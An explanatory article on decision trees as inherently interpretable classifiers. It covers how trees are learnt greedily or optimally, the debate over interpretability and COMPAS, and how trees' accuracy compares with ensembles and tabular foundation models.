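# Inherently interpretable classifiers: decision trees over features a person can inspect

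## What makes a decision tree interpretable by construction?

A decision tree is a classifier, a rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate email. It assigns the class through a series of questions about the case's features, which are measured or computed properties like a patient's age or the number of links in an email. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the first algorithm for growing such trees to 1963. They count trees and their close relatives among the most popular methods for people who want to read a model as well as use it.

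Researchers call a decision tree inherently interpretable, or interpretable by construction, because a person can read its structure directly, without a second model to explain it. By contrast, people call a deep neural network a black box because it has too many numerical weights for anyone to follow. They also use the term for simpler formulas that a company keeps secret.

### A tree for ten emails

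Suppose someone wants to separate spam from legitimate email and has ten correctly labeled emails. Each email has two features: whether the sender is known and how many links the text contains.

| Sender | Links | Number of emails | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Fewer than two | 2 | Legitimate |
| Known | Two or more | 2 | Legitimate |
| Unknown | Fewer than two | 1 | Legitimate |
| Unknown | Two or more | 5 | Spam |

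The following tree classifies all ten correctly.

```
Is the sender known?
├── yes: legitimate (4 emails)
└── no:  Are there at least two links?
         ├── yes: spam (5 emails)
         └── no:  legitimate (1 email)
```

Each question is a split. A split usually compares one feature with a threshold, here two links; the question about the sender has only two possible answers and needs no threshold. The three end points are leaves, and each leaf gives the predicted class. As Molnar, in *Decision trees*, puts it, the splits divide the data into subsets, with every case in exactly one of them. A path is the series of answers that leads a case from the first question, the root, to a leaf. Written out, the three paths are three rules:

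- If the sender is known, the email is legitimate.
- If the sender is unknown and there are at least two links, the email is spam.
- If the sender is unknown and there are fewer than two links, the email is legitimate.

Rudin and colleagues note that anyone can rewrite a tree as a rule list, which a reader works through from the top until a rule applies, or as an unordered set of rules. Both forms make the same predictions as the tree. For the emails, the unordered version is a single line: spam if the sender is unknown and there are at least two links, legitimate otherwise.

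### Why the rules are the whole model

Each split sends a case down exactly one branch, so every email, including a new one, ends in exactly one leaf. The three leaves correspond to the conditions *s* = 1; *s* = 0 and *l* ≥ 2; and *s* = 0 and *l* < 2, where *s* is 1 for a known sender and 0 for an unknown one, and *l* is the number of links. The computer classifies an email by applying these same rules, with no further arithmetic.

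This tree is globally transparent, meaning that a person can read its rule for every possible case as well as the reason for one prediction. A reader can therefore work out how it will classify cases missing from the data. For example, it classifies an email with forty links from a known sender as legitimate, because links don't affect the result once the sender is known. Someone worried about hijacked accounts can spot that weakness before the first such email arrives. The ten training emails would not have revealed it, since the tree classifies all of them correctly.

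### Explanations that come afterwards

People usually explain a black-box model post hoc, using a separate method after training. The explanation may be a simpler model that imitates the original, a score for each feature's importance, or, for images, a saliency map that highlights the most influential pixels. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, counts it as an advantage that these methods can be applied to existing models without sacrificing predictive performance. However, the explanation can differ from what the model computes.

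For example, suppose the owner of the email tree hides it, and an analyst who sees only its predictions proposes a simpler account, that emails from unknown senders are spam. This account matches the tree on nine emails out of ten, but it omits links, so a sender who wants to avoid the filter learns nothing useful from it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user who knows only that it is right 90% of the time cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. This argument holds for explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, but it is too strong for partial ones. For example, "This filter never flags a known sender" is true of the email tree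 but does not describe the whole tree. Partial statements are incomplete, which Rudin treats as a separate fault. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produces essentially the same saliency map for the class "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps show which pixels the network relies on, but not how it uses them.

A post-hoc explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. This was at issue in a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the score, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that ProPublica built the linear model itself. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and because age and criminal history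 both correlate with race, a model fitted to its scores can rely on race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues still describe the score's dependence on race as unclear, and outsiders cannot check the formula because it is secret.

Post-hoc explanation methods also disagree with one another. According to *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), different techniques for scoring the importance of features give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) accepts much of this evidence, including a proof that widely used scoring methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Oh still defends using the methods in science, where a rough account of a model can suggest a hypothesis about nature that researchers then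 test by experiment. That seems right for science, but the defence depends on the experiment, and a defendant who receives a rough account of a risk score has no such way to check it.

### Three things "transparent" can mean

Lipton's paper is also the standard source for what a transparent model should offer, and it distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse.

A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and step through its calculation in reasonable time. The email tree passes easily because classifying any email takes at most two questions. Lipton notes that the size of a model, particularly a tree, can grow much faster than the work of classifying one case. A tree with ten questions on every path has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves. A person could follow one path in a minute or two but could not hold all 1,024 in mind. Lipton therefore denies that trees as a class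 are intrinsically interpretable, and suggests that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts has its own intuitive meaning, as a split on "diastolic blood pressure over 150" does. A model that uses heavily engineered or anonymous features is not decomposable, however small it is.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution for linear models, but not for deep networks. Trees fall somewhere in between. The usual procedure for growing one is simple to follow, but, as Rudin and colleagues point out, it never goes back to repair a bad early split, so it may miss the best tree. Readers don't need algorithmic transparency to understand the finished rules, because the email rules mean the same thing whether an algorithm or a person wrote them.

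Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still use Lipton's headings to sort the sixteen interpretable methods they compared on 216 datasets. They list trees as simulatable, and ensure this by limiting ordinary trees to a depth of at most six questions. They use "algorithmic transparency" slightly differently from Lipton, to mean that a person can inspect the route from input to output.

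### Rudin's case and the main reply to it

Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that where a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of trying to explain a black box. One reason is that the explanations can be unfaithful to the model. Another is that people often have to combine a model's score with facts outside the database. For example, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If the model were readable, they would see that this factor is missing.

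A form with more entries also leaves more room for clerical error. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of a typing mistake, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin's main example is a three-rule list that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its rates of true and false positives on those data are similar to those of COMPAS. One county is far too little evidence that simple rules are always as accurate as complex models, but COMPAS's hundred-odd extra factors seem not to have improved its predictions there. Many people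 would object to predicting an arrest because someone is young and male, and they can object because they can read the rule. Rudin and colleagues state as a principle that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it but does not create that trust.

Rudin derives two possible mandates from this. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Rudin and colleagues exempt low-stakes uses of machine learning, such as advertising, from both mandates.

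The main objection to calling trees interpretable by construction is that there is no agreed way to tell which models are interpretable, or how much. Lipton made this complaint in 2016, and later work has repeated it more often than answered it. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) observes that people have called trees interpretable since the beginning of machine learning without a commonly accepted, rigorous definition of the word. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) calls interpretability an opinion. Billa and colleagues measured accuracy and training time on hundreds of datasets but did not measure interpretability, because it has no accepted metric.

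*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a user if translating the input into human terms and letting the user work out the answer always gives the same result as running the model and translating its output. In the email tree, "*s* = 0, *l* = 5" translates to "unknown sender, five links", and a reader who knows the rules concludes "spam", as the tree does. Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user and is a matter of degree. Checking it directly can require many comparisons, since two yes-or-no features give four combinations and thirty give more than a billion. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

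Rudin had already conceded that no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because what helps a reader differs between medicine, credit and image recognition. The defence is that accuracy has no single measure either, and people choose among a dozen according to the task. The comparison holds only in part, because once someone has chosen a measure of accuracy, the predictions and the correct classes determine the score. A leaf count is just as easy to compute, but whether nurses or judges better understand a tree with fewer leaves depends on the nurses or judges. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) makes this distinction in its subtitle, which describes transparency as necessary but insufficient for comprehension.

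The reply seriously weakens the case for the stronger mandate, since a regulator would have to decide which models count as interpretable. It weakens the narrower claim about trees much less. A tree's printed rules are the computation it performs, however interpretability is defined, but this doesn't guarantee that a reader will find them useful.

### Conditions for a readable tree

The most obvious condition is that the tree be small. For tabular data, Rudin and colleagues treat sparsity, usually a small number of leaves, as part of interpretability because they say people can handle only about seven items at once. They add that smaller is not always better, since experts may distrust a very crude rule for a complicated problem.

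How small a tree can be depends partly on its features. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two classes on either side of the diagonal line *y* = *x*. Ordinary splits test one feature at a time, so they can cut the plane only horizontally or vertically, and the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. The simple concept "*y* exceeds *x*" becomes a large set of if-then rules. The predictions may be accurate and each case's path can be traced, but according to the paper, the rules are no more informative to a human than a neural network's weights. A spam filter would have the same problem if spam were email with more links than sentences, but it would need only one split if links minus sentences were itself a feature.

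The features also have to mean something to the reader. If the two email features were relabeled "*x*₇" and "*x*₁₂", the tree would make the same predictions, but a reader could no longer learn anything about email from its rules. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make the equivalent point about linear models for images, whose inputs are pixels that individually give no clue to the decision. Rescaling can also make the features in ordinary tables harder to interpret, because it may remove their familiar units.

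Finally, the model has to be a single tree. Practitioners often combine hundreds in an ensemble, such as a random forest, in which the trees vote on the class. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but called them good, not great, predictors, and gave forests the A+ for prediction. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied the loss of interpretability formally, by asking how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. One such question is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse a given prediction. For one tree, an algorithm can answer this in time that grows moderately with the size of the tree. For ensembles the problem is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. It remains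 hard even if each tree is limited to a fixed small size, but several such questions become tractable when the ensemble has only a few trees. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, however, is NP-complete even for a single tree.

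## How is a tree learnt, and how small can it be?

Most software grows a decision tree greedily. It chooses the question that looks best at the moment, divides the data, and repeats this in each part without reconsidering earlier choices. The classic greedy programs are CART (Classification and Regression Trees, 1984) and C4.5 (1993). Greedy methods such as CART are still the most widely used, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026).

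### Choosing a split

To compare questions, the algorithm needs a number for how mixed the classes in a group are. CART uses Gini impurity, which for two classes is

*G* = 1 − *p*₀² − *p*₁²,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of the two classes in the group. It is 0 if all cases belong to one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally common. The ten emails from the previous section include five spam and five legitimate ones, so their impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. CART tries each question, computes the impurity of the two resulting groups, and averages them in proportion to their size.

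| First question | One group | Other group | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sender known? | 4 legitimate (0) | 5 spam, 1 legitimate (0.278) | 0.167 |
| Are there at least two links? | 3 legitimate (0) | 5 spam, 2 legitimate (0.408) | 0.286 |

The question about the sender leaves less impurity, so CART splits on it first. The four emails from known senders are all legitimate and form a leaf. The question about links completely separates the classes among the other six, so the tree is finished.

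For a numerical feature, the algorithm sorts the cases and tries a threshold in each gap between neighbouring values. This is why printed trees often contain odd-looking numbers. Marton's example tree, trained on simulated credit applications, tests whether the applicant is older than 26.5.

C4.5 measures the mixture by entropy, −*p*₀ log₂ *p*₀ − *p*₁ log₂ *p*₁, instead of Gini impurity. The entropy of the emails starts at 1 and falls to 0.39 after the question about the sender or 0.60 after the one about links, so C4.5 also chooses the question about the sender.

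*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) explains that greedy methods need a measure that improves when a question separates the classes better, even if the number of errors stays the same. They therefore optimise a stand-in for accuracy, such as Gini impurity, instead of accuracy itself. Suppose a group has eight legitimate emails and two spam, and a question divides it into five legitimate emails on one side and three legitimate plus two spam on the other. The best prediction on both sides is "legitimate", so there are two errors before the question and two after it, although the question has narrowed the search for spam to half the emails. Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24.

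### Stopping and pruning

Without a limit, the algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class or no question can separate the remaining cases. In noisy data, the last splits mostly fit the noise, and one mislabeled email can get its own leaf. Users can limit the depth or require a minimum number of cases in each leaf. However, stopping early is risky because a split that looks unpromising may make a very useful later split possible. CART and C4.5 therefore grow a large tree and then cut it back, which is called pruning.

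CART adds a fixed penalty for each leaf and removes splits that reduce the error by less than the penalty they add. In the email tree, the question about links adds one leaf and corrects one error in ten, so CART keeps it if the penalty is below 0.1. Practitioners usually choose the penalty by cross-validation. They hold out part of the data, prune with several penalties, and keep the penalty whose trees predict the held-out cases best.

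C4.5 instead treats the training cases in each leaf as a small sample and makes a pessimistic estimate of the leaf's true error rate. With the default setting, the leaf with one legitimate email counts as 0.75 errors and the leaf with five spam emails as 1.2, although neither makes any errors on the training data. Merging them would produce a leaf with six emails and one actual error, which counts as about 2.3 errors. This is more than the total for the two separate leaves, so C4.5 keeps the question that splits them.

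### Where greedy choice goes wrong

Suppose a company has offices in Paris and London, and each receives 25 emails in French and 25 in English. An email is spam if it is not in the local language. Half of the emails in each language are spam, as are half of the emails at each office. Splitting on either feature alone therefore leaves the impurity at 0.5, but a tree that splits on both classifies every email correctly with four leaves.

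Now suppose the time of day is a weak clue, with 60% of the spam in each office arriving at night, compared with 40% of the legitimate email. Splitting on time lowers the impurity to 0.48, so the greedy algorithm does that first. Language and office again look useless individually, among both the night emails and the day emails. If the algorithm stops when no split helps, the tree has two leaves and misclassifies 40 emails. If it continues, it has to repeat the splits on language and office for each time of day, and the tree ends up with eight leaves instead of four. CART's pruning can't repair this, because it removes splits from the bottom and the unnecessary one is at the top.

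Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 1974 proof that greedy trees can be arbitrarily larger than necessary, though in practice the problem is usually milder. They also describe a 1995 experiment in which Murthy and Salzberg generated data from known trees and tried to recover those trees greedily. The average path in the greedy trees was about as long as in the true ones, but the longest path was about twice as long. This difference would barely affect the computation needed to classify individual cases, but it would make the whole tree harder to read.

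Some patterns need a large tree however well it is learnt. If the class depends on whether an odd number of *n* yes-or-no features are true, every correct tree has at least 2ⁿ leaves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes decision diagrams as a remedy. Their branches can rejoin further down, so the diagram for this pattern needs only about two questions per feature.

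### Searching for the best small tree

The alternative to greedy learning is to define what makes a whole tree good and then search for the best one. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimise

*R* = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves).

The penalty λ sets how much accuracy each extra leaf must add. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than one case in a hundred. With λ = 0.05, the full email tree has a penalized error of 0 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, compared with 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20 for the tree that splits only on the sender and 0.55 for a single leaf. If λ rises above 0.1, the two-leaf tree becomes the best.

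Finding the minimum is hard. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the smallest tree, measured by the lengths of its paths, is NP-complete. The number of candidates explains why brute force fails. With ten yes-or-no features there are about 5.3 million ways to arrange the questions in a tree of depth three or less, as Hu and colleagues report. For depth four, the same kind of count gives about 56 trillion. (Their published figure for depth four is far larger, but their formula allows 2ⁿ places below *n* splits when there are only 2*n*.)

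Finding an optimal tree becomes easier in a formal sense if the size of the tree is fixed in advance. *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time* (He and Little, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time is at worst proportional to *K*! × *N* × *M*ᴷ, where *K* is the number of splits, *N* the number of cases and *M* the number of candidate questions. For fixed *K* this is polynomial in *N* and *M*, but for seven splits, 1,000 cases and 100 candidate questions it comes to about 5 × 10²⁰, so practical programs have to avoid examining most of the trees.

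*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) lists the main ways to find an optimal tree, including integer programming, logical solvers, dynamic programming and branch and bound. Hu and colleagues' program, OSDT, uses branch and bound. It builds trees piece by piece. For each partial tree, it computes the lowest objective value that any completion could have. If this is no lower than the value for the best complete tree found so far, OSDT discards the partial tree and all its completions.

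For example, suppose λ = 0.05 and the program has already found the email tree, whose error plus leaf penalty is 0.15. It then considers trees that start with the question about links. The emails with fewer than two links are all legitimate and form a leaf. The others are mixed, but any tree that splits them further has at least three leaves, so its leaf penalty alone is at least 0.15. None of these trees can improve on the email tree, so the program doesn't need to build them. With twenty features instead of two, the same short calculation would rule out an enormous number of trees.

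OSDT has further shortcuts. If two cases have identical features but different classes, every tree must misclassify one of them, which raises the lowest possible objective value. Each leaf in an optimal tree must classify at least a share λ of all cases correctly, so the program can ignore questions that split off tiny groups.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced its successor, GOSDT, which adds dynamic programming. Once a question has divided the data, the best tree for one part doesn't depend on the best tree for the other, so the program can solve them separately and add their objective values. The same part also turns up repeatedly. For example, the group "unknown sender, at least two links" contains the same five emails whichever question comes first. GOSDT identifies each group by the cases in it, not the questions that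 led to it, so it finds the best tree for that group only once.

Hu and colleagues found that existing methods often produced trees that were optimal or close to it on the training data, though sometimes the trees were clearly worse. On Monk1, a small artificial benchmark, OSDT found a tree with 100% accuracy. The tree from BinOCT, an earlier program that considers only trees with all their leaves at the same depth, had 91% accuracy and included two useless splits.

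An "optimal" tree has the lowest objective value on the training data among trees that use the candidate questions, so the choice of candidates matters. Some programs save time by never placing a threshold between neighbouring cases of the same class. On a dataset that Lin and colleagues constructed, this shortcut lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

In *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation*, He (2025) makes the more serious complaint that many papers prove that their shortcuts are safe without proving that the program searches every tree. He ran two programs said to solve the same problem and got trees with significantly different objective values from the same data, so either at least one of the claims is wrong or the problems differ. This is a good reason to doubt that a particular tree labelled "optimal" really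 is, but much less of a reason to avoid the tree, since anyone can still read it and measure its errors on new cases.

### Searching near the root only

Exact search remains slow when there are many features or the tree is deep. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), dynamic programming methods that are stopped early typically return an incomplete or lopsided tree, which may be worse than a greedy one. OSDT reduces this risk by starting from CART's solution, and GOSDT gives an upper bound on how far its current tree is from optimal.

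Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, propose a compromise between greedy and optimal search. They observed that greedy splits do the most harm near the root, where each affects many cases and many later questions. Near the leaves, the greedy choice is usually almost as good as the best one. Their algorithm, SPLIT, tries all combinations of questions down to a chosen "lookahead" depth and completes each greedily. It keeps the combination with the lowest total loss, and can then replace the greedy lower parts with optimal ones.

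The office emails show why this works. With a lookahead depth of one, SPLIT tries each of the three features at the root. After a split on language, the office determines the class in both branches, so the greedy algorithm chooses it next. This produces the four-leaf tree without errors. Pure greedy search misses that tree because it scores the language split without accounting for the splits that could follow.

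For trees of depth five, Babbar and colleagues set the lookahead depth to two. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT. They report that SPLIT is often more than 100 times as fast as its competitors, with negligible loss of accuracy. A variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead one question at a time all the way down the tree and usually took about a second. For very small trees these methods save little time, because GOSDT itself needs only about a second. Babbar and colleagues also prove that for some data SPLIT comes arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy while a purely greedy method stays near 50%, no better than a coin toss. The office emails are a smaller example of similar data.

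An independent comparison in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) was less favourable to SPLIT. Across 26 datasets, with a training limit of 15 minutes, SPLIT averaged 80.3% accuracy and CART 85.2%. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that SPLIT does at least as well as a greedy method on the training objective under the same constraints. SPLIT also requires yes-or-no features, and a crude conversion of numbers into such features could explain part of the gap. Still, it makes sense to run CART alongside SPLIT on new data.

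### What the extra search gains

Van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest comparison of greedy and optimal trees, using 109 real datasets with two classes. They limited both kinds of tree to the same depth, tuned tree size by cross-validation, and measured accuracy on held-out cases. The optimal trees were more accurate by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five.

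Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. This explains why earlier studies disagreed. Optimal trees did better in studies that gave CART the same depth limit, but often did worse in those that let CART grow freely. After training on 10,000 cases of electricity price data, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. The main benefit of better search is therefore a smaller tree, which matters most to people who intend to read it.

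The difference remains even with more data. In one experiment, van der Linden and colleagues generated cases from random trees of depth three. With more than 1,000 cases, both methods reached 100% accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves on average where eight were enough. When they limited CART to a depth of four, one more than the true trees needed, its accuracy levelled off at 98%, because beyond a certain point extra data no longer changed its greedy choices.

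They also tested an old worry that a thorough search will find patterns that exist only by chance. Optimal trees did overfit small datasets when nobody tuned their size, but with tuning they coped with noise better than greedy trees. Optimal trees that minimised Gini impurity, a stand-in measure, were significantly less accurate on new cases than those that minimised errors directly. Gini impurity is therefore useful because greedy search needs it, not because it is a better goal.

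The average gain is modest, and in a smaller test with the original numerical features the gains of 1.2 and 1.4 points were not statistically significant. The gain also varies widely between datasets, and Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap sometimes reached 10 points. Measuring the gap is now quick for moderate problems. Van der Linden and colleagues' program handles trees of depth four with 100,000 cases and about 250 yes-or-no features in minutes. Exact search becomes difficult beyond depth five, but a tree of depth six can already have 64 leaves, which is more than most people would want to read.

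### Splits that do more work

Another way to shrink a tree is to let each split combine several features. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as in "0.8 × links − 0.5 × sentences > 1". One such split can follow a diagonal boundary that single-feature splits can only approximate with a series of steps. He and Little note that trees with oblique splits are often smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones.

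Oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of features, are harder to find and read than splits on a single feature. Choosing even one that minimises errors is NP-hard. A split on two features can be drawn as a line on a chart, but to see why a case went left at a split on thirty features, a reader would have to weigh thirty numbers against one another. A tree with only three such splits is therefore still hard to read.

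Upadhya and Cohen keep to one feature per split but replace the threshold with a curve, called a shape function. A case goes left if the curve is at or below zero at that case's feature value, and right if it is above. For example, very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous. An ordinary tree needs two splits to separate them from normal temperatures, but a single curve can send both extremes the same way. In an artificial example, two curved splits replaced six ordinary ones.

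The ShapeCART algorithm learns a curve by first growing a small ordinary tree on one feature, which divides the feature's values into intervals. It then assigns each interval to the left or right branch to minimise impurity. It does this for every feature and keeps the best split. On the 26 datasets, its trees averaged 86.3% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for CART, and a version with up to three branches per split reached 87.8%.

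A reader can see each curve as a small chart, which is an advantage over long weighted sums. But the boundaries between a curve's intervals are thresholds too, so a count of splits understates how much there is to read. In one of Upadhya and Cohen's printed trees, three of the nodes would each need at least three additional ordinary splits. They acknowledge that curves may take more effort to interpret and that nobody has tested these trees on human readers. A curve probably helps when its shape is familiar, as with temperature. If it jumps back and forth several times for no apparent reason, a few ordinary splits might be easier to question.

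### When no single tree is the model

The most accurate tree-based methods combine many trees instead of using one. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and takes a vote among them. A boosted ensemble adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and sums their outputs. According to Marton, boosted ensembles are still considered the state of the art for tabular data.

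Each tree in an ensemble is still readable, but its rules alone are not the classifier's rules. Suppose three trees vote on each email. One predicts spam if the sender is unknown, another if there are at least two links, and the third if the email arrived at night. The ensemble flags an email from a known sender if it arrives at night with at least two links, because the other two trees outvote the first. To find this rule, a reader has to combine the trees, which is easy here because there are only eight combinations of answers. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although many contain contradictory conditions and can never occur.

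Marton's ensemble gives each tree a weight that varies from case to case, which is meant to recover some of the lost transparency. If one tree receives nearly all the weight for an applicant, the path through that tree is a fair account of the decision. For another applicant, the weight may be spread over dozens of trees, leaving no short path to read.

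## How much accuracy does a readable tree give up?

A single readable tree may be less accurate than an ensemble. Researchers disagree about how large the loss is and whether it generally occurs.

### Two positions

Breiman, who helped invent both CART and random forests, thought it was normal for a readable tree to lose accuracy. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and gave single trees a B for prediction. The US defence research agency DARPA later published a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

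Rudin's view is that on structured data with meaningful features, complex classifiers such as boosted trees often do no better than much simpler ones. Rudin (2025) restates this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* for problems with noisy outcomes, where cases with identical features can belong to different classes. But Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always falls as models become sparser, particularly when they are extremely small. Rudin also counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. Additive models could therefore match black boxes on a dataset where a tree with eight leaves does much worse.

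If Breiman was right, accuracy on new cases should keep rising with model complexity on most datasets. If Rudin is right, accuracy should level off early on noisy tabular data, and very different methods should score similarly. Large gaps between methods should then occur mainly when a model is tiny or the features almost completely determine the outcome.

Both sides first argued from experience. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers such results normal. In her own project on failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved predictions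 more than changing the algorithm did. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit when their data is fixed. However, a team could also use a readable model to find the errors and then train a black box on the cleaned data.

### Trees against other readable models

Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interpretable methods. They tested seven classification methods on 79 real datasets with two classes. They also tested nine regression methods, which predict a number instead of a class, on another 137 datasets. Including tuning, this took more than 700,000 training runs. They scored classifiers mainly by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases the model flags.

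In classification, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model, did slightly better than the rest. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did clearly worse. The results for ordinary trees, GOSDT's optimised trees, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a neural additive model overlapped too much to rank these methods reliably.

GOSDT's trees were significantly smaller than ordinary ones, but they scored slightly lower and took roughly a hundred times as long to train. The lower scores are surprising, since van der Linden and colleagues found optimal trees more accurate than greedy ones of the same depth. The settings may explain the difference. Billa and colleagues set GOSDT's penalty per leaf to at least 0.01, so an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of all cases, which rules out many small improvements. They also found GOSDT sensitive to class imbalance, which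 makes sense with this penalty. If only 5% of cases are positive, 1% of all cases is equal to a fifth of the positives. A tree that never predicts the positive class would then be 95% accurate but have an F1 score of zero.

Ordinary trees did worse relative to logistic regression when a single feature separated the classes well. On regression tasks, they finished in the lowest group and did badly on data with a strong linear trend or many features. Their rank also fell when the test cases had a different range of outcomes from the training cases. Trees probably do worse at regression than at classification because a leaf predicts the same number for every case in it, so any variation within the leaf counts as error, while a classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of a boundary.

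Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which classifier would do best from properties of the dataset, such as its size and class balance, with little success. Someone who wants to know whether a tree is accurate enough for a particular problem therefore has to train one and compare it with alternatives.

All of these methods are interpretable, so the benchmark does not measure how their accuracy compares with that of black boxes. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. This supports Rudin's view of interpretable models in general, but it is only indirect evidence about trees. The finding is also compatible with black boxes being more accurate on average.

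### Boosted ensembles and tabular foundation models

An older result suggests that simple models are often only modestly less accurate than black boxes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on standard datasets. Suppose that always guessing the more common class is right 70% of the time and the best complex model is right 90% of the time. A simple model that achieved nine-tenths of that 20-point improvement would be right 88% of the time.

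*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on the latest TabPFN model, states that tabular foundation models overtook boosted trees on the standard benchmarks for small and medium-sized datasets within the previous year. Marton's description of boosted ensembles as the state of the art for tables is therefore out of date for datasets of that size. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, trained on synthetic prediction problems. A user gives it a table of cases with known classes along with the new cases, and it predicts the missing classes in a single pass. The first version handled about a thousand rows, and *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports strong results with up to 50,000.

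Tabular foundation models typically lead boosted trees by a few points. *TabTune* (2025) reports a lead of two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, averaged 0.828. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047.

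The advantage does not always hold. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the two on medical data, including the intensive-care databases MIMIC and eICU, using a score where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| SUPPORT2 | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| MIMIC | 0.819 | 0.792 |
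| eICU | 0.792 | 0.759 |

The differences on the first two datasets are smaller than the variation between runs, but XGBoost's leads on MIMIC and eICU are well above it. Foundation models can also be slow. In *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), XGBoost classified a full batch of test cases in as little as 5 to 19 milliseconds, while TabPFN took up to 47 seconds.

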